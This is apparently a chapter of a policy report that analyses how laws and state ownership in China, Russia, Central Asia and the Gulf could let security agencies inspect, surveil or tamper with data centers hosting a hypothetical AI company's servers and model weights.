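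Police can inspect from a distance or in person. The final rules encourage online checks because they disturb companies less, according to the ministry's summary in Xinhua's *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026). In these checks, police may probe a system for weaknesses or run a penetration test, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. Only police at the level of a prefecture-sized city or above may organize these tests. The draft also required them to tell the company the time and scope beforehand, and forbade them to disrupt its systems.

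The draft required at least two officers for in-person visits, who must show police identification and an inspection notice from a police authority at county level or above. They may enter machine rooms, question managers, copy information related to the inspection, check how security measures are working and run technical tests. According to Xinhua, the final rules require police to inform the cyberspace authority and the relevant industry regulator before a visit, and police should carry out joint inspections where possible. This is meant to spare companies duplicate visits. Because the notice goes to regulators, it doesn't give the operator time to warn its tenants.

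The rule on inspection frequency changed between the draft and the final version. The draft told police to make yearly visits to operators of critical infrastructure and of networks at level three or above in China's five-level protection scheme. (At level three, a successful attack would threaten national security or severely threaten public order.) The law firm Hunton describes the final rule as a cap. The ministry also wants police to set a reasonable frequency and scope for visits. But the draft allowed special inspections whenever necessary, and if the final rule keeps that exception, police could still return after reaching the cap.

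Under the final rules, officers must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, and they face legal liability if they neglect their duties, abuse their powers or leak state secrets. The draft had separate rules for private security firms that help the police. It required background checks on those doing the technical tests and made them liable to punishment if they broke into networks unlawfully or stole data. A company that refuses an inspection risks the same fines under the Cybersecurity Law as one that refuses technical support.

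These inspections differ from intelligence work. Officers check whether the operator has met a list of legal duties. Under the draft, they write a record that the operator's manager can sign or dispute, and they may use what they learn only to protect cybersecurity. Nothing in the draft allows them to install monitoring equipment or change a tenant's server. An agency whose officer planted an interposer during an inspection would have to rely on another law, such as Article 17 of the Intelligence Law.

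But the same police force does both kinds of work. Its intelligence branch is one of the agencies in Article 5, and the results of a penetration test would be very useful to colleagues who wanted to break in. The draft forbids the police to pass such results to other organizations, but Tern can't check whether one office of the ministry shares them with another. A routine inspection would also be a convenient explanation for an outage.

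The inspections may also strengthen the duty to assist, because an operator that resisted a request might later have to explain itself to inspectors. Under the draft, inspectors check whether the company gives the police technical support for protecting national security, preventing terrorism and investigating crime. ChinaTechNews describes a similar item in the final version, which requires companies to maintain the capability to assist.

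### The dispute over Article 7

The debate over Article 7 concerns both its wording and how much that wording matters in China. Tanner sees the Intelligence Law as a shift from defense to offense. Earlier laws mostly required people to help stop foreign spies. He reads this one as creating a duty to help China's own intelligence gathering, which may bind foreign companies and organizations operating in China as well as Chinese ones.

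Much of the text of China's National Intelligence Law supports Tanner's reading. Article 7 covers intelligence work in general, Article 10 lets the agencies work at home and abroad, and Article 14 lets them demand help. The word "assist" also suggests active help, not just standing aside. Tanner points out that the law never defines intelligence work and has no procedure for suspending an improper demand. Before the law passed, a corporate security specialist worried that state security officials could turn up at a company's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical cooperation.

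The drafting history leaves some doubt about whether the duty to assist covers companies. A May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" and social "groups" among those who had to assist, but lawmakers removed both words. An operator might argue that they meant to spare companies. But a company is still an organization in the ordinary sense of the word, and Tanner notes that officials could also approach its employees as individuals or citizens. A shift manager could then have to assist even if his employer did not.

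Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who founded the website China Law Translate, doubts that Article 7 requires active help. He notes that the law punishes only those who obstruct intelligence work, not those who merely decline to assist. The penalty articles also cover leaks and impersonating an agent, but none mentions a failure to support, assist or cooperate. The words "according to law" may also support his reading, since they could mean that another statute must specify each duty before anyone can enforce it.

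Two other statutes support Daum's point about penalties. The Cybersecurity Law fines network operators that don't provide technical support, and the Counter-Espionage Law penalizes telecoms and internet companies that don't assist. The Intelligence Law has no penalty for refusing to help, which suggests that lawmakers left it out deliberately. Daum's reading is less secure because the law does punish people who "obstruct" intelligence work and doesn't define the word. An agency might well treat a manager's refusal to give officers a server password as obstruction, even though the manager has only declined to help.

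Daum's reading offers data centers little reassurance, because the two other statutes specifically penalize companies that run networks. A cloud provider that declines to help the Ministry of State Security can be fined, at least if the ministry describes its request as protecting national security, whereas a restaurant owner may not be penalized for refusal alone.

A third view is that the law made little difference. Hanna Carlsson, in a 2025 brief for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, treats it as confirming existing practice. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* takes a middle position, that the law "codifies existing practice and adds significant new principles".

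This view is largely right about the entry powers. Tanner himself notes that earlier legislation, especially the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law, already contained similar ones. The view fits Article 7 less well, because the earlier duty to help catch spies is narrower than Article 7's duty to help with intelligence of any kind. The statutes also can't show what agencies did before 2017, so the claim about practice needs evidence beyond the statutes.

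If, as the Carlsson view holds, agencies obtained cooperation before there was a clear statute, tenants can't tell even from a careful reading of the statute how much cooperation agencies can get now. An operator with a good legal argument for refusing might still comply because it expects trouble with its licences or fears other consequences of refusing.

On the text alone, Tanner seems right that a duty to help exists and that it extends to offensive spying. Daum is right that the Intelligence Law sets no penalty for simply refusing to help. Either way, Articles 16 and 17 allow agents to enter premises and install equipment themselves.

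The secrecy duties are less open to dispute, since they apply under all three readings, but their scope is unclear. According to the brief from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, a newer category called work secrets adds to the vagueness. It covers information that falls short of a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. A cautious employee would probably treat any visit by officers as secret, even if no one had told her to.

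### Foreign subsidiaries and Chinese operators abroad

A foreign company's subsidiary in China must obey all these laws. Tanner observes that Article 7 seems to limit the duty on individuals to Chinese citizens but doesn't limit the duty on organizations to Chinese ones. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in 2023 that China's laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist its intelligence efforts. Foreign ownership also doesn't change who controls physical access to a data center. Amazon runs its Beijing region through the local company Sinnet. Apple also accepted Chinese jurisdiction, and according to Geopolitechs it invested in a data center in Guizhou to store Chinese users' iCloud data.

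An engineer Tern flew in from Canada would be in a slightly better position than local staff. She is not a Chinese citizen, so Article 7 would not seem to require her personally to help. But agents can question her under Article 16, and the Counter-Espionage Law lets them examine her equipment. If they accuse her of violating that law, the Ministry of State Security can order her to leave China, and bar her from returning for ten years if it deports her. The ministry's decision is final. If she refuses to cooperate, she could lose access to the servers she came to inspect.

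Whether the duty applies to Chinese companies abroad is less clear. Suppose Tern avoids China and rents servers in Southeast Asia from the local subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company. Under the broad reading, the subsidiary must still help Chinese intelligence. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), takes this view, describing Article 7 as a requirement "for all Chinese everywhere". Article 7 contains no territorial limit, and Article 10 covers work abroad.

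There are decent arguments against that reading. A subsidiary registered in another country is an organization under that country's law, and "any organization" can't literally mean every organization in the world. The Cybersecurity Law, which has the clearer duty of technical support, applies to networks within mainland China. CSET explains in a note to its translation that this wording excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the latest amendments widened that law's effect abroad, but the relevant article covers foreigners who endanger China's cybersecurity and does not require a Chinese company's foreign data center to help the police.

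The entry powers are also much weaker abroad, where Chinese agents would need the host state's consent to use them. To reach Tern's rack in person, they would need help from the operator's local staff, who might be committing a crime under local law by giving it.

The parent company, however, is in China, as are its directors and probably many of its engineers. An agency can make demands of them without relying on the broad reading of Article 7. The parent can instruct its subsidiary, change its managers or send a technician, and Chinese citizens who work for the subsidiary remain citizens while abroad. The local staff may never learn the reason for an instruction from headquarters, such as a request to take a particular server out of service for an hour.

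Headquarters may not need local staff to tamper with the subsidiary's servers. If engineers in China manage those servers over the company's network, they could load altered firmware remotely, and both they and the agency that asked them to do it would be on Chinese territory. Before signing with such an operator, Tern should ask which country's staff can change the servers' firmware, and whether the host state's law or the contract lets Tern cut off that access.

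## Russia: security-service equipment installed at the operator

Under Russia's main system, SORM (the Russian abbreviation for System for Operative Investigative Activities), the operator buys surveillance equipment, installs it on its own network and connects it to the Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's main domestic security agency. The FSB can then search the operator's data from its own offices without telling the operator, whereas Chinese officers who want physical access to a data center have to visit it or find someone inside to help them. SORM gives the FSB standing access to the operator's traffic and records, but not to the inside of a tenant's servers.

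### How an operator connects to the FSB

SORM is usually a server with a dedicated line to FSB equipment, according to Meduza's *Russia’s surveillance expansion isn’t really about telecoms anymore*. Officers send their searches from a control panel at the other end of the line.

The most detailed official description of the procedure is a set of questions and answers that the FSB wrote for freight forwarders, companies that arrange the transport of goods. Russia now requires them to install SORM too. Meduza found the draft technical rules for forwarders nearly identical to those for hosting providers (companies that rent out servers), so the steps are probably similar, though the deadlines may differ.

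A forwarder must apply to the FSB within 45 days of entering an official register. The FSB assigns the company one of its units, which drafts the installation plan. The company then has 15 months to carry out the plan. It may choose its own supplier or build the system itself, but the FSB unit sets the technical conditions for the connection, and the equipment must be in Russia. The unit then tests whether the system works and all the agreed data arrive. If the test succeeds, both sides sign a document and the system goes into operation.

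The FSB unit now has remote access around the clock, and the company's staff play no direct part in its searches. The company must get the unit's agreement before any maintenance that might interrupt the connection. Employees who work on the installation must not disclose how the company deals with the FSB or what methods the agency uses, but the FSB assures them that they may still go abroad on holiday.

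Telecoms operators have also had to deal with certification. *A market of black boxes* (Ermoshina, Loveluck and Musiani, 2021) draws on interviews with Russian internet providers, equipment sellers and activists between 2017 and 2019, and describes a slow process in which several institutions each certify part of the system. One interviewee said that legalizing the second generation of SORM took ten years, during which providers defended themselves in court by pointing out that no certified equipment existed. By contrast, the FSB tells forwarders that their systems need no certificate.

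Operators do not see what the FSB collects. Order No. 6, which the communications ministry issued in 2008 for telecoms networks, required safeguards to keep the operator's own technicians from learning about the searches. The shift manager in a Russian version of Tern's hall could work near the equipment every night without finding out whose data it had sent.

### From telephone exchanges to server halls

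The first generation, SORM-1, dates from 1995 and taps telephones. SORM-2 followed in 1998 for internet traffic. SORM-3, from 2014, collects data from all kinds of communication and stores it for a long time. The Yarovaya law of 2016 greatly expanded the storage duties.

The State Duma's *Федеральный закон от 31 июля 2023 г. № 406-ФЗ* (2023) brought hosting providers under the system by adding Article 10.2-1 to Russia's information law. The article covers anyone who provides computing power for information in a system permanently connected to the internet, including Tern's cloud provider. The communications ministry, in agreement with the security agencies, sets requirements for this computing power so that the agencies can carry out their work, and providers must meet them. Providers must also identify every customer and keep the agencies' methods secret. Since February 1, 2024, only companies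 in a register kept by Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, may offer hosting.

The position of the local firm in Tern's case is less clear. The article refers to providing computing power, and the firm arguably provides none because it supplies only floor space, electricity and cooling. According to the law firm Gorodissky, a foreign hosting company can register only if it has a branch, representative office or subsidiary in Russia. This gives the FSB a local office or company to deal with.

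A May 2026 order probably covers many of the firms that the hosting rules do not. It applies to any organization with its own autonomous system number, which identifies a network that announces its own blocks of addresses to the rest of the internet. Large data centers often have such a number, as do many banks and universities. A 2019 law had already brought these networks under FSB oversight, and amendments in 2023 required their owners to keep records of user activity for three years.

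The order gave owners of networks other than telecoms operators a technical specification for sending user data. They had lacked one, and can no longer plausibly say that they don't know how to comply. The list of data they must send is unchanged, because a government decree fixes it and a ministry can't change it. Telecoms operators already sent all the data in the order, as Meduza found when it compared the order with an earlier one from 2018. Press reports, among them Meduza's *Russia’s digital ministry expands the list of user data*, nevertheless presented the order as an expansion of the data that telecoms operators must hand over. The Record's *Russia upgrades rules for its digital spy system to better track citizens* also says that the authorities expanded the range of searchable data.

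The storage duties depend on the kind of company. The telecoms figures below come from Ermoshina and colleagues and reflect the 2018 rules. The figures for online services combine The Moscow Times' *Russia's FSB Orders Banks to Install Surveillance Systems by 2027* with a change reported in the law firm ALRUD's *TMT Legal Digest*.

| Company | Data | Storage period |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms operator | Content of calls, messages and other traffic | 30 days at first, rising by 15% a year |
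| Telecoms operator | Records of who communicated, when and from where | Three years |
| Online service that lets users exchange messages | Content of messages | Six months |
| Online service that lets users exchange messages | Records of messages and users | Three years since January 2026, previously one |
| Owner of a network with its own autonomous system number | User details and location, every action in its system, payments, and data that users' devices send automatically | Three years |

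One company can belong to several of these groups. The FSB's regional office will apparently decide whether such a company must install several systems. Anton Nesterov, who researches internet surveillance, told Meduza that he expects these companies to add a software module rather than a second device.

Tern itself might count as one of the online services. The FSB has put banks in this group because their apps let customers exchange messages, and has told them to install SORM by 2027. Tern's lawyer could argue that chatbot users write to a machine, not to one another. If the argument failed, Tern would have to store its users' conversations in Russia and give the FSB remote access to them.

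### The cost of complying and of refusing

A hosting company pays between 300,000 and 1 million rubles for the surveillance equipment and software, and market participants estimate the total cost at 5 to 10 million rubles, according to www1.ru's *Рост тарифов на хостинг-услуги в России в 2025 году* (2024). Providers were planning to raise their prices by 5% to 10% for 2025, partly because of this cost.

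For years, many internet providers went without SORM. Ermoshina and colleagues cite an estimate that it was missing or badly configured at 70% of providers. Courts dealt with 451 violations in 2017 and fined 196 operators, but a fine of 30,000 to 50,000 rubles was often cheaper for small and medium-sized companies than the equipment.

The state has since raised the fines and tied them to revenue. Under a law of July 2025, a company that fails to install SORM pays 0.001% to 0.003% of its annual revenue, with a minimum of 1 million rubles (about $10,700 at the exchange rate The Moscow Times used). Repeat offenders pay 0.01% to 0.03%, according to *Штрафы за отсутствие СОРМ* (Moiseev, 2026). Moiseev dates the revenue-based fines to 2024, probably because he is writing about telecoms operators, while The Moscow Times is writing about online services.

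These percentages are so small that the minimum fine applies to every first offender with revenue below about 33 billion rubles, which makes it a flat fine for most companies. Even a repeat offender with revenue of 10 billion rubles would pay at most 3 million rubles, less than the estimated cost of complying. Moiseev calls the penalties for repeat offenses critical for medium-sized and large operators, but he works for a company that sells SORM equipment. The 2026 case he describes ended in a fine of 1 million rubles.

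Removal from the register is a greater threat to a hosting provider. If Roskomnadzor finds a violation, the provider has at most ten working days to fix it and report back. If the provider fails to do so, Roskomnadzor can remove it from the register, which bars it from doing business. Operating outside the register also carries a fine of 600,000 to 1 million rubles under Article 13.54 of the Code of Administrative Offences, in force since January 2026. The same article penalizes hosting providers for violations in drawing up the SORM plan with the agencies.

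Fast-growing operators are especially likely to be fined because, according to Moiseev, the most common violation is opening a new data center or extending a network without immediately installing SORM there. A company that builds halls for AI servers would have to plan for the FSB connection from the start.

### What reaches the FSB and what stays on the server

SORM gives the FSB copies of traffic and records about users. Encryption limits the value of the traffic, and providers told Ermoshina and colleagues that storing encrypted traffic was of little use because investigators could not read most of it. When Tern loads the weights onto the server over the network, SORM would record only their encrypted form.

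The cloud provider's records would be more useful to the agency because they show who rents which servers, who pays for them, and when and from where Tern's engineers log in. That would help the agency choose a rack and a time when the engineers are unlikely to be logged in.

SORM doesn't read a server's memory, which holds a model's weights and current conversations while the model runs. The 2023 law allows requirements for the provider's "computing power" in general, so a ministry could arguably use it to demand more than traffic and records. But as far as Meduza's comparison shows, the technical rules for hosting providers describe a system for storing and transmitting records about users. Installing an interposer on a server's memory would need another legal basis.

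SORM permanently places a surveillance server for the FSB inside the operator's premises. The technicians who install, repair and update it have a standing reason to be in the building. Tern's racks may be in another room, but a technician servicing the server is already past the guards.

The FSB allows forwarders to use a software module for SORM, in which case there may be no device and the module would run inside the operator's information systems. Whether that is better for a tenant depends on how well the cloud provider separates its customer records from the software that controls its servers. A badly designed module with access to both might provide a way to reach the firmware.

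Under Order No. 6, telecoms operators that used communications equipment for which no SORM requirements existed had to give the agency a room for its own equipment if it asked for one. The room had to be fitted so that the operator's staff could not enter without permission from an agency representative. The operator also needed permission to put anything else in the room. The order concerns telecoms networks and doesn't mention customers' servers.

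The connection also means that the operator deals regularly with a particular FSB office, and this relationship may matter as much as the equipment. The head of an association of small providers told Ermoshina and colleagues that officers sometimes "come in person, plug into the network and listen". Small companies without SORM answered requests by phone or email. According to the study, officers in most investigations would rather visit the provider and ask about a client than use SORM. An operator that has worked with the same officers for years might well find it awkward to ask them for paperwork when they want to see a rack.

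### Database copies and the data-center register

Since April 1, 2026, the FSB has also been able to demand free copies of organizations' databases if they contain information it needs for its duties. The power excludes databases the agency already accesses through SORM. Officers could use it to demand Tern's stored chat logs. It seems poorly suited to obtaining the weights, because a trained model is not a database in the ordinary sense, although the provision as Meduza quotes it does not define the term. In either case the company would make the copy, so nobody would need to open a server.

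A separate law that took effect on March 1, 2026 defines a data center in Russian law for the first time and requires the digital ministry to keep a register of them. The government sets requirements for the buildings and their operators, including on information security. According to *The law regulating the operations of data centres has been adopted*, a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, the register should let the state control what data centers do. The summary doesn't mention a right of entry for the FSB. Under the new law, data-center operators don't need a telecoms licence, which could remove some of them from the telecoms version of SORM, but those that run their own networks or rent out servers remain under the other rules.

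### Can FSB officers enter the hall?

SORM gives nobody the right to walk up to a tenant's rack. For that, officers would turn to two older laws, both from 1995.

Article 13 of the law on the FSB lets officers enter the premises of any organization if they have sufficient grounds to believe that someone is committing, or has committed, a crime there that the FSB investigates. This power is for criminal cases and would not obviously cover a visit to copy a foreign company's model.

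Article 6 of Russia's law on operational-search activities allows the FSB and other agencies to inspect premises and buildings and obtain computer information, among other measures. The grounds in Article 7 include threats to the country's state, economic or information security. Under Article 15, officers may act openly or in secret and may seize objects and materials. Article 8 requires a judge's decision for measures that intrude on people's homes or private communications. Inspecting a data hall would presumably not require one, because it is not a home, but reading users' conversations would.

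Article 15 of the FSB law may be the most useful provision for someone who wants to tamper with a server. It requires companies to assist the FSB, and telecoms providers to add equipment and software to their systems when the agency asks. It also allows the FSB to second officers to a company, whoever owns it, with the consent of the company's head. A seconded officer would have a staff pass and could be in the data hall on any working day.

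These powers are less explicit than China's. Unlike Article 17 of China's National Intelligence Law, neither law gives a general right to take over a building for intelligence work and set up equipment there. "Additional equipment" also seems better read as interception equipment on the operator's network, not a circuit board in a customer's server, but an operator that needs the FSB to approve its SORM plan is in a weak position to insist on that reading.

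### The Strasbourg rulings

The European Court of Human Rights has examined SORM twice and ruled against Russia both times. Its judgments give a foreign tenant little practical help, but they are valuable independent evidence of how the system works.

Roman Zakharov, a Russian editor, sued to have equipment removed that mobile operators had installed under an unpublished ministry order. He said it let the FSB intercept all calls without prior approval from a judge. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *European Court* (2016), the district court dismissed his claim because he had not proved that the operators had passed on his communications unlawfully. Such proof was practically impossible to obtain because neither he nor the operators could see what the FSB collected.

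In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights rejected Russia's objection that Zakharov was not a victim and found a violation of the right to private life. Russian law required a judge's approval for interception, but officers did not have to show that approval to the operator and had the technical means to intercept communications without it. The court was also concerned that the system kept no logs of searches, which made misuse almost impossible to investigate. Tern would face the same difficulty if it suspected that someone had searched its records.

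The second case concerned encryption. In July 2017 the FSB demanded that the messaging service Telegram hand over data to decrypt the messages of people suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without creating a backdoor that others might also use, and a Moscow court ordered it blocked in Russia (EU Law Analysis, 2024). Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, was among those who challenged the demand. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that the duties to store everyone's communications, give the security services access to them and decrypt them violated the same right. The ruling was unanimous, according to Privacy International's *Podchasov v. Russia*.

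The duty to decrypt limits how far Tern can rely on encryption. If Russia treated Tern as a messaging service, the FSB could demand the means to read its users' conversations and have the chatbot blocked if Tern refused. The FSB would still have no key to the weights, unless Tern used the same key for the conversations and the weights.

By the time of the Podchasov ruling, Russia no longer accepted the court's authority. The Council of Europe, which the court belongs to, had expelled Russia in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights that September. The court could still rule on events before that date, but under a law of June 2022, Russia does not carry out judgments that became final after March 15, 2022. That law does not cover the older Zakharov judgment, yet Russia has extended SORM to hosting companies,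 banks and freight forwarders since that judgment.

### Kazakhstan and its neighbors

A company like Tern is unlikely to rent AI servers in Russia because of sanctions and export controls. It could more easily rent them in Kazakhstan, which has a similar system.

Kazakhstan's security service, the National Security Committee, issued rules in 2017 that give it real-time access to networks. Recorded Future's *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025) reports that, as in Russia, internet providers must install the equipment and do not learn how the authorities use it. When the Swedish mobile company Tele2 left Kazakhstan, it said it could not tell how often the authorities used the system or whether they had the required warrant.

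Recorded Future describes Kazakh rules for telecoms and internet providers but does not report a hosting rule like Russia's. The equipment that monitors Tern's traffic might therefore be in a different building, at the telecoms company that connects the data center. That would be better for Tern, since the people who service the equipment would have no reason to enter the hall. Encryption should also protect the content of the traffic, although the Kazakh government has tried to get around it. In 2019 the government temporarily made internet providers require their customers to install a certificate that allowed encrypted web traffic to be intercepted. Apple, Google and Mozilla then blocked the certificate in their browsers.

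Operators in Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan must install SORM-compliant equipment to hold a licence. In Kyrgyzstan, at least eleven state agencies can use the system, including the customs and border services. Providers there must store subscriber records for three years. In Uzbekistan, prosecutors approve warrants for intercepting internet traffic without a judge's review. Belarus requires that remote searches leave no trace in the operator's logs. Since 2022, it has also required online platforms to store user data and give the authorities direct access.

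Much of this equipment comes from Russian companies, partly because of its price. In 2012 a Kyrgyz parliamentary committee found that it cost a third as much as the equivalent from Verint, an American-Israeli firm. Recorded Future thinks Russia can probably get into systems that its companies have sold abroad. It bases this on the suppliers' ties to Russia's security services and the value of the data, but doesn't document a case. The inference is reasonable, because whoever builds and updates a surveillance system is well placed to leave a way in. A tenant in Kazakhstan should therefore assume that Russia may also see whatever the equipment collects. If the Russian supplier sends its own technicians to maintain the equipment, they will need access to the building that houses it, which in some cases could be the data center.

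## Gulf states: licences, security agencies and state-owned operators

The published laws of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are less explicit about intelligence officers' access to data centers than China's or Russia's. They mostly let telecoms regulators inspect equipment. Qatar's law is broader, but vague about access to buildings. The published laws are an incomplete guide, partly because the UAE has never published its current law on state security. Ownership may also matter more than these laws, because the company that builds a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh often belongs to the state or to a member of the ruling family, who can enter the building as its owner without any special legal power.

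### Four laws and the five questions

Most public information about these powers comes from four laws. The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree-Law No. (3) of 2003 Regulating Telecommunications* (2003) has an official English version. The UAE's state security law, also from 2003, is public only as a leaked copy, which MENA Rights Group's *The UAE State Security Apparatus* (2022) analyzes. Saudi Arabia's main text is the *Law of Telecommunications and Information Technology* (Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, 2022), supplemented by bylaws from the telecoms regulator, CST. Qatar's telecom law dates from 2006, and the phone company Vodafone and the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote a summary of it, published by Global Network Initiative (2017).

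| Law | Who must comply | What officials may demand | Who approves | Ban on telling customers | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE telecom law | Licensed telecoms companies; anyone who controls telecoms equipment | Inspection of equipment, entry to premises | The regulator; the Cabinet for security instructions | None | Fine of 50,000 to 1 million dirhams (about $14,000 to $272,000) |
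| UAE state security law (leaked copy) | State bodies; companies the government has invested in | Files and information; a security office inside the company | The agency itself | MENA Rights Group mentions none | MENA Rights Group mentions none |
| Saudi telecom law and bylaws | Licensed or registered providers; suspected violators | Inspection, copies of data, seizure of devices | The regulator's inspectors | None in the law | Fine of up to 25 million riyals (about $6.7 million), suspension of the service or a licence ban |
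| Qatari telecom law | Telecoms companies that serve the public | Whatever national security requires, including direct access to the network | Any security agency, without a judge | The summary mentions none | Possible loss of licence |

### The UAE's open law and its secret one

The UAE telecom law gives the security services no power of their own to enter a data center. It fines people who refuse entry to officials, but only if the officials come in accordance with the law or its regulations, and the law itself never sets out when they may enter. The inspectors are employees of the telecoms regulator who look for violations of the telecom law. They may examine telecommunications equipment, which the law defines as equipment designed to send, receive or deliver telecoms services. That definition fits the switch connecting a server rack to the outside world better than the servers themselves.

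Whether the local firm needs a telecoms licence depends on what it sells. Floor space and cooling are not telecoms services, but the definition of those services includes transmitting data and installing or repairing equipment that will connect to a public network. A firm that connects its tenants to telecoms companies might therefore need a licence. Under Article 34, an applicant can't appeal a licensing decision, so a firm that depends on a licence has good reason to avoid quarrels with officials.

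The law also allows instructions in the interest of national security, either from a committee that represents the president's office, the vice-president's office and the Cabinet (Article 3) or from the regulator's board with the Cabinet's approval (Article 10). Both articles describe general instructions to the telecoms sector, so neither seems a natural basis for a demand about one rack. Article 43 exempts government entities, including the state security forces, from permits for telecoms equipment. An agency could therefore use its own monitoring equipment without asking the regulator, but it would still have to be let into the building.

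The United Arab Emirates' state security law is a more likely basis for a visit by security agents. Its predecessor, *Federal Law No. 4 on State Security* (1974), was public. It let the agency's head issue any instructions he thought necessary, and all "concerned bodies and institutions" had to follow them. Agents could enter and search homes and public places. A data hall is neither, so an operator might have had grounds to refuse entry. But government employees and any "related person", a term the law didn't define, also had to assist the agency when it asked.

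The UAE replaced that law in 2003 and amended the new one in 2011. It published neither text, although its constitution requires publication within two weeks. In 2022, the UN Committee against Torture called on the UAE to publish the rules. But according to MENA Rights Group, the law was still secret when the agency, the State Security Apparatus, reached its fiftieth anniversary.

For physical access, the most important provision in the leaked copy lets the agency set up security offices in companies that the government has invested in. Officers based there would presumably have building passes and a reason to be on site every day. Russia's FSB can also place officers in companies, but only with the consent of the company's head. MENA Rights Group's summary of the Emirati law mentions no such condition.

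This provision may cover G42, the company building Stargate UAE, because Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, Mubadala, has invested in it. "The government" in a federal law could be read to mean the federal government and not one emirate's fund. But that distinction may matter little in practice, because the agency answers only to the president, who is also the ruler of Abu Dhabi.

The leaked copy also lets the agency's head appoint "associates" to carry out its tasks, and a maintenance technician might be one of them. The head can hold suspects for up to 90 days before they see a prosecutor, and can deport those who are foreign. Most private-sector workers in the UAE are foreigners, so a shift manager in Abu Dhabi who fell under suspicion would probably worry more about losing his home and job than about the fines in the telecom law.

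This account warrants some caution because MENA Rights Group campaigns against the agency's abuses and relies on a copy that another activist organization obtained. The 2011 amendments could also have changed any of these provisions.

The UAE's terrorism and cybercrime laws define threats to the state very loosely, which widens the range of cases the agency may investigate. The cybercrime law may also have the effect of requiring secrecy. According to MENA Rights Group, Article 22 makes it punishable by prison to use the internet to send an organization documents or data that may harm the state's interests or reputation. An email telling Tern that state security had spent a night examining one of its racks might well be covered.

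In 2012, the UAE created a separate cybersecurity authority, which checks whether certain organizations meet its security requirements. The government's summary of the authority's role, ICP's *National E-Security Authority*, doesn't mention a right to enter premises.

### Saudi inspectors and the officers they may bring

Saudi Arabia's telecom law gives officials clearer access to the machines. It covers information technology as well as telecoms, including systems that process or store data. The regulator's board can require providers of particular IT services to register or get a licence. The law could easily apply to Tern's cloud provider, and perhaps to the local firm.

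Under Article 25, the regulator's inspectors may visit licensed companies, review their systems and databases, and take copies. The inspectors may ask security agencies for help when necessary. Company staff must not obstruct them and must provide the facilities and information they request. CST's bylaws let inspectors seize and examine any devices or systems used in IT services, and take any other step they consider necessary and relevant to the inspection. One inspector may do all this alone, whereas China's Counter-Espionage Law requires at least two officers for a search.

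These are powers to check compliance. They don't explicitly allow an inspector to add a circuit board to a server or change its firmware, and he must show his credentials and list any seized devices in his report. But if he takes a server away for examination and asks a security agency to help, the agency's officers will have the machine and plenty of time to tamper with it. They would have no legal basis for doing so, but Tern would have trouble finding out whether they had.

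Inspectors may come only during business hours. The two officers who arrived at Tern's hall at night might have to return in the morning, though they could argue that a data center's business hours cover the whole day. A company penalized for obstructing an inspection can challenge the penalty in court within 30 days, but the penalty takes effect as soon as the company receives notice.

The law also requires providers to tell users promptly if their information "is compromised in any way". This duty is subject to other laws, and it probably doesn't cover copies an inspector takes during a lawful visit.

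The regulator has other ways to influence an operator. A provider needs the regulator's agreement before making a significant change in senior management, and anyone who wants to buy 5% or more of a licensed provider needs approval from the regulator's board. An operator that turned inspectors away would need the same regulator's approval for its next major appointment or sale.

In urgent circumstances, the minister may also compel one provider to give others access to its facilities and systems in the public interest. This is presumably meant to keep services running, but if one of the other providers were a state-owned telecoms company, its technicians could enter the first provider's data hall.

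Saudi security agencies may well have powers beyond those in the telecom law. The law's inspection powers apply "without prejudice to relevant statutory provisions", so they don't displace any powers under the kingdom's separate laws on cybercrime, terrorism and state security. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would place some data centers under foreign law, and Bahrain's cloud law already does something similar for some foreign customers' data.

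### Qatar's open-ended duty to comply

Article 59 of Qatar's telecom law requires service providers to comply with whatever the security authorities require for national security, and to develop their networks accordingly. According to the Global Network Initiative's summary, agencies can approach a company directly and may have it build a capability that gives them access to its network without the company's control or oversight. A government department might also take over the network. No judge reviews any of this. Such a capability would amount to standing access much like Russia's SORM, but the summary describes what the law permits, not a system that Qatar has built.

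The summary covers telecoms companies and doesn't discuss entering a data center or opening a customer's server. An agency could try to use Article 59 against a cloud provider that also sold network services. Qatar's cybercrime law defines service providers more broadly to include those who process or store information, a definition that clearly includes Tern's cloud provider.

Encryption may also be hard to rely on in Qatar. Vodafone believed that a telecoms company couldn't lawfully offer end-to-end encryption it couldn't break. If the same reasoning applied to cloud services, an operator might hesitate to host a tenant that kept its keys in Canada. Some of the details may be out of date, because the summary dates from May 2017 and the business news site Zawya reports that a law of that year amended the telecom law and strengthened the regulator's powers.

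### When the state owns the operator

In the Gulf, officials seeking access may already control the operator, whereas all five questions assume that they come from outside and need its cooperation.

According to MENA Rights Group, Khaled bin Mohammed headed the State Security Apparatus in 2022. He is the UAE president's son and a nephew of Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser, who controls G42. At that time, the agency could have made a request to G42 through the two men without a written record. G42's data-center company, Khazna, is also partly funded by MGX, a state-backed investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs.

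Saudi Arabia's main state-backed AI company is Humain, whose backer is the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the fund and has chaired Humain since he launched it in 2025. He is also prime minister, so he leads both Humain and the government that might want access to its data centers.

Suppose Tern rents its servers in a hall owned by a company like these. The two officers arrive without a letter, because the shift manager's boss has already phoned to say they are coming. The manager follows his employer's instruction, as he would any other, rather than complying with a law, and he writes "visitors" in the log. Nobody has approved a demand or threatened a penalty, so there is no decision that a court could review.

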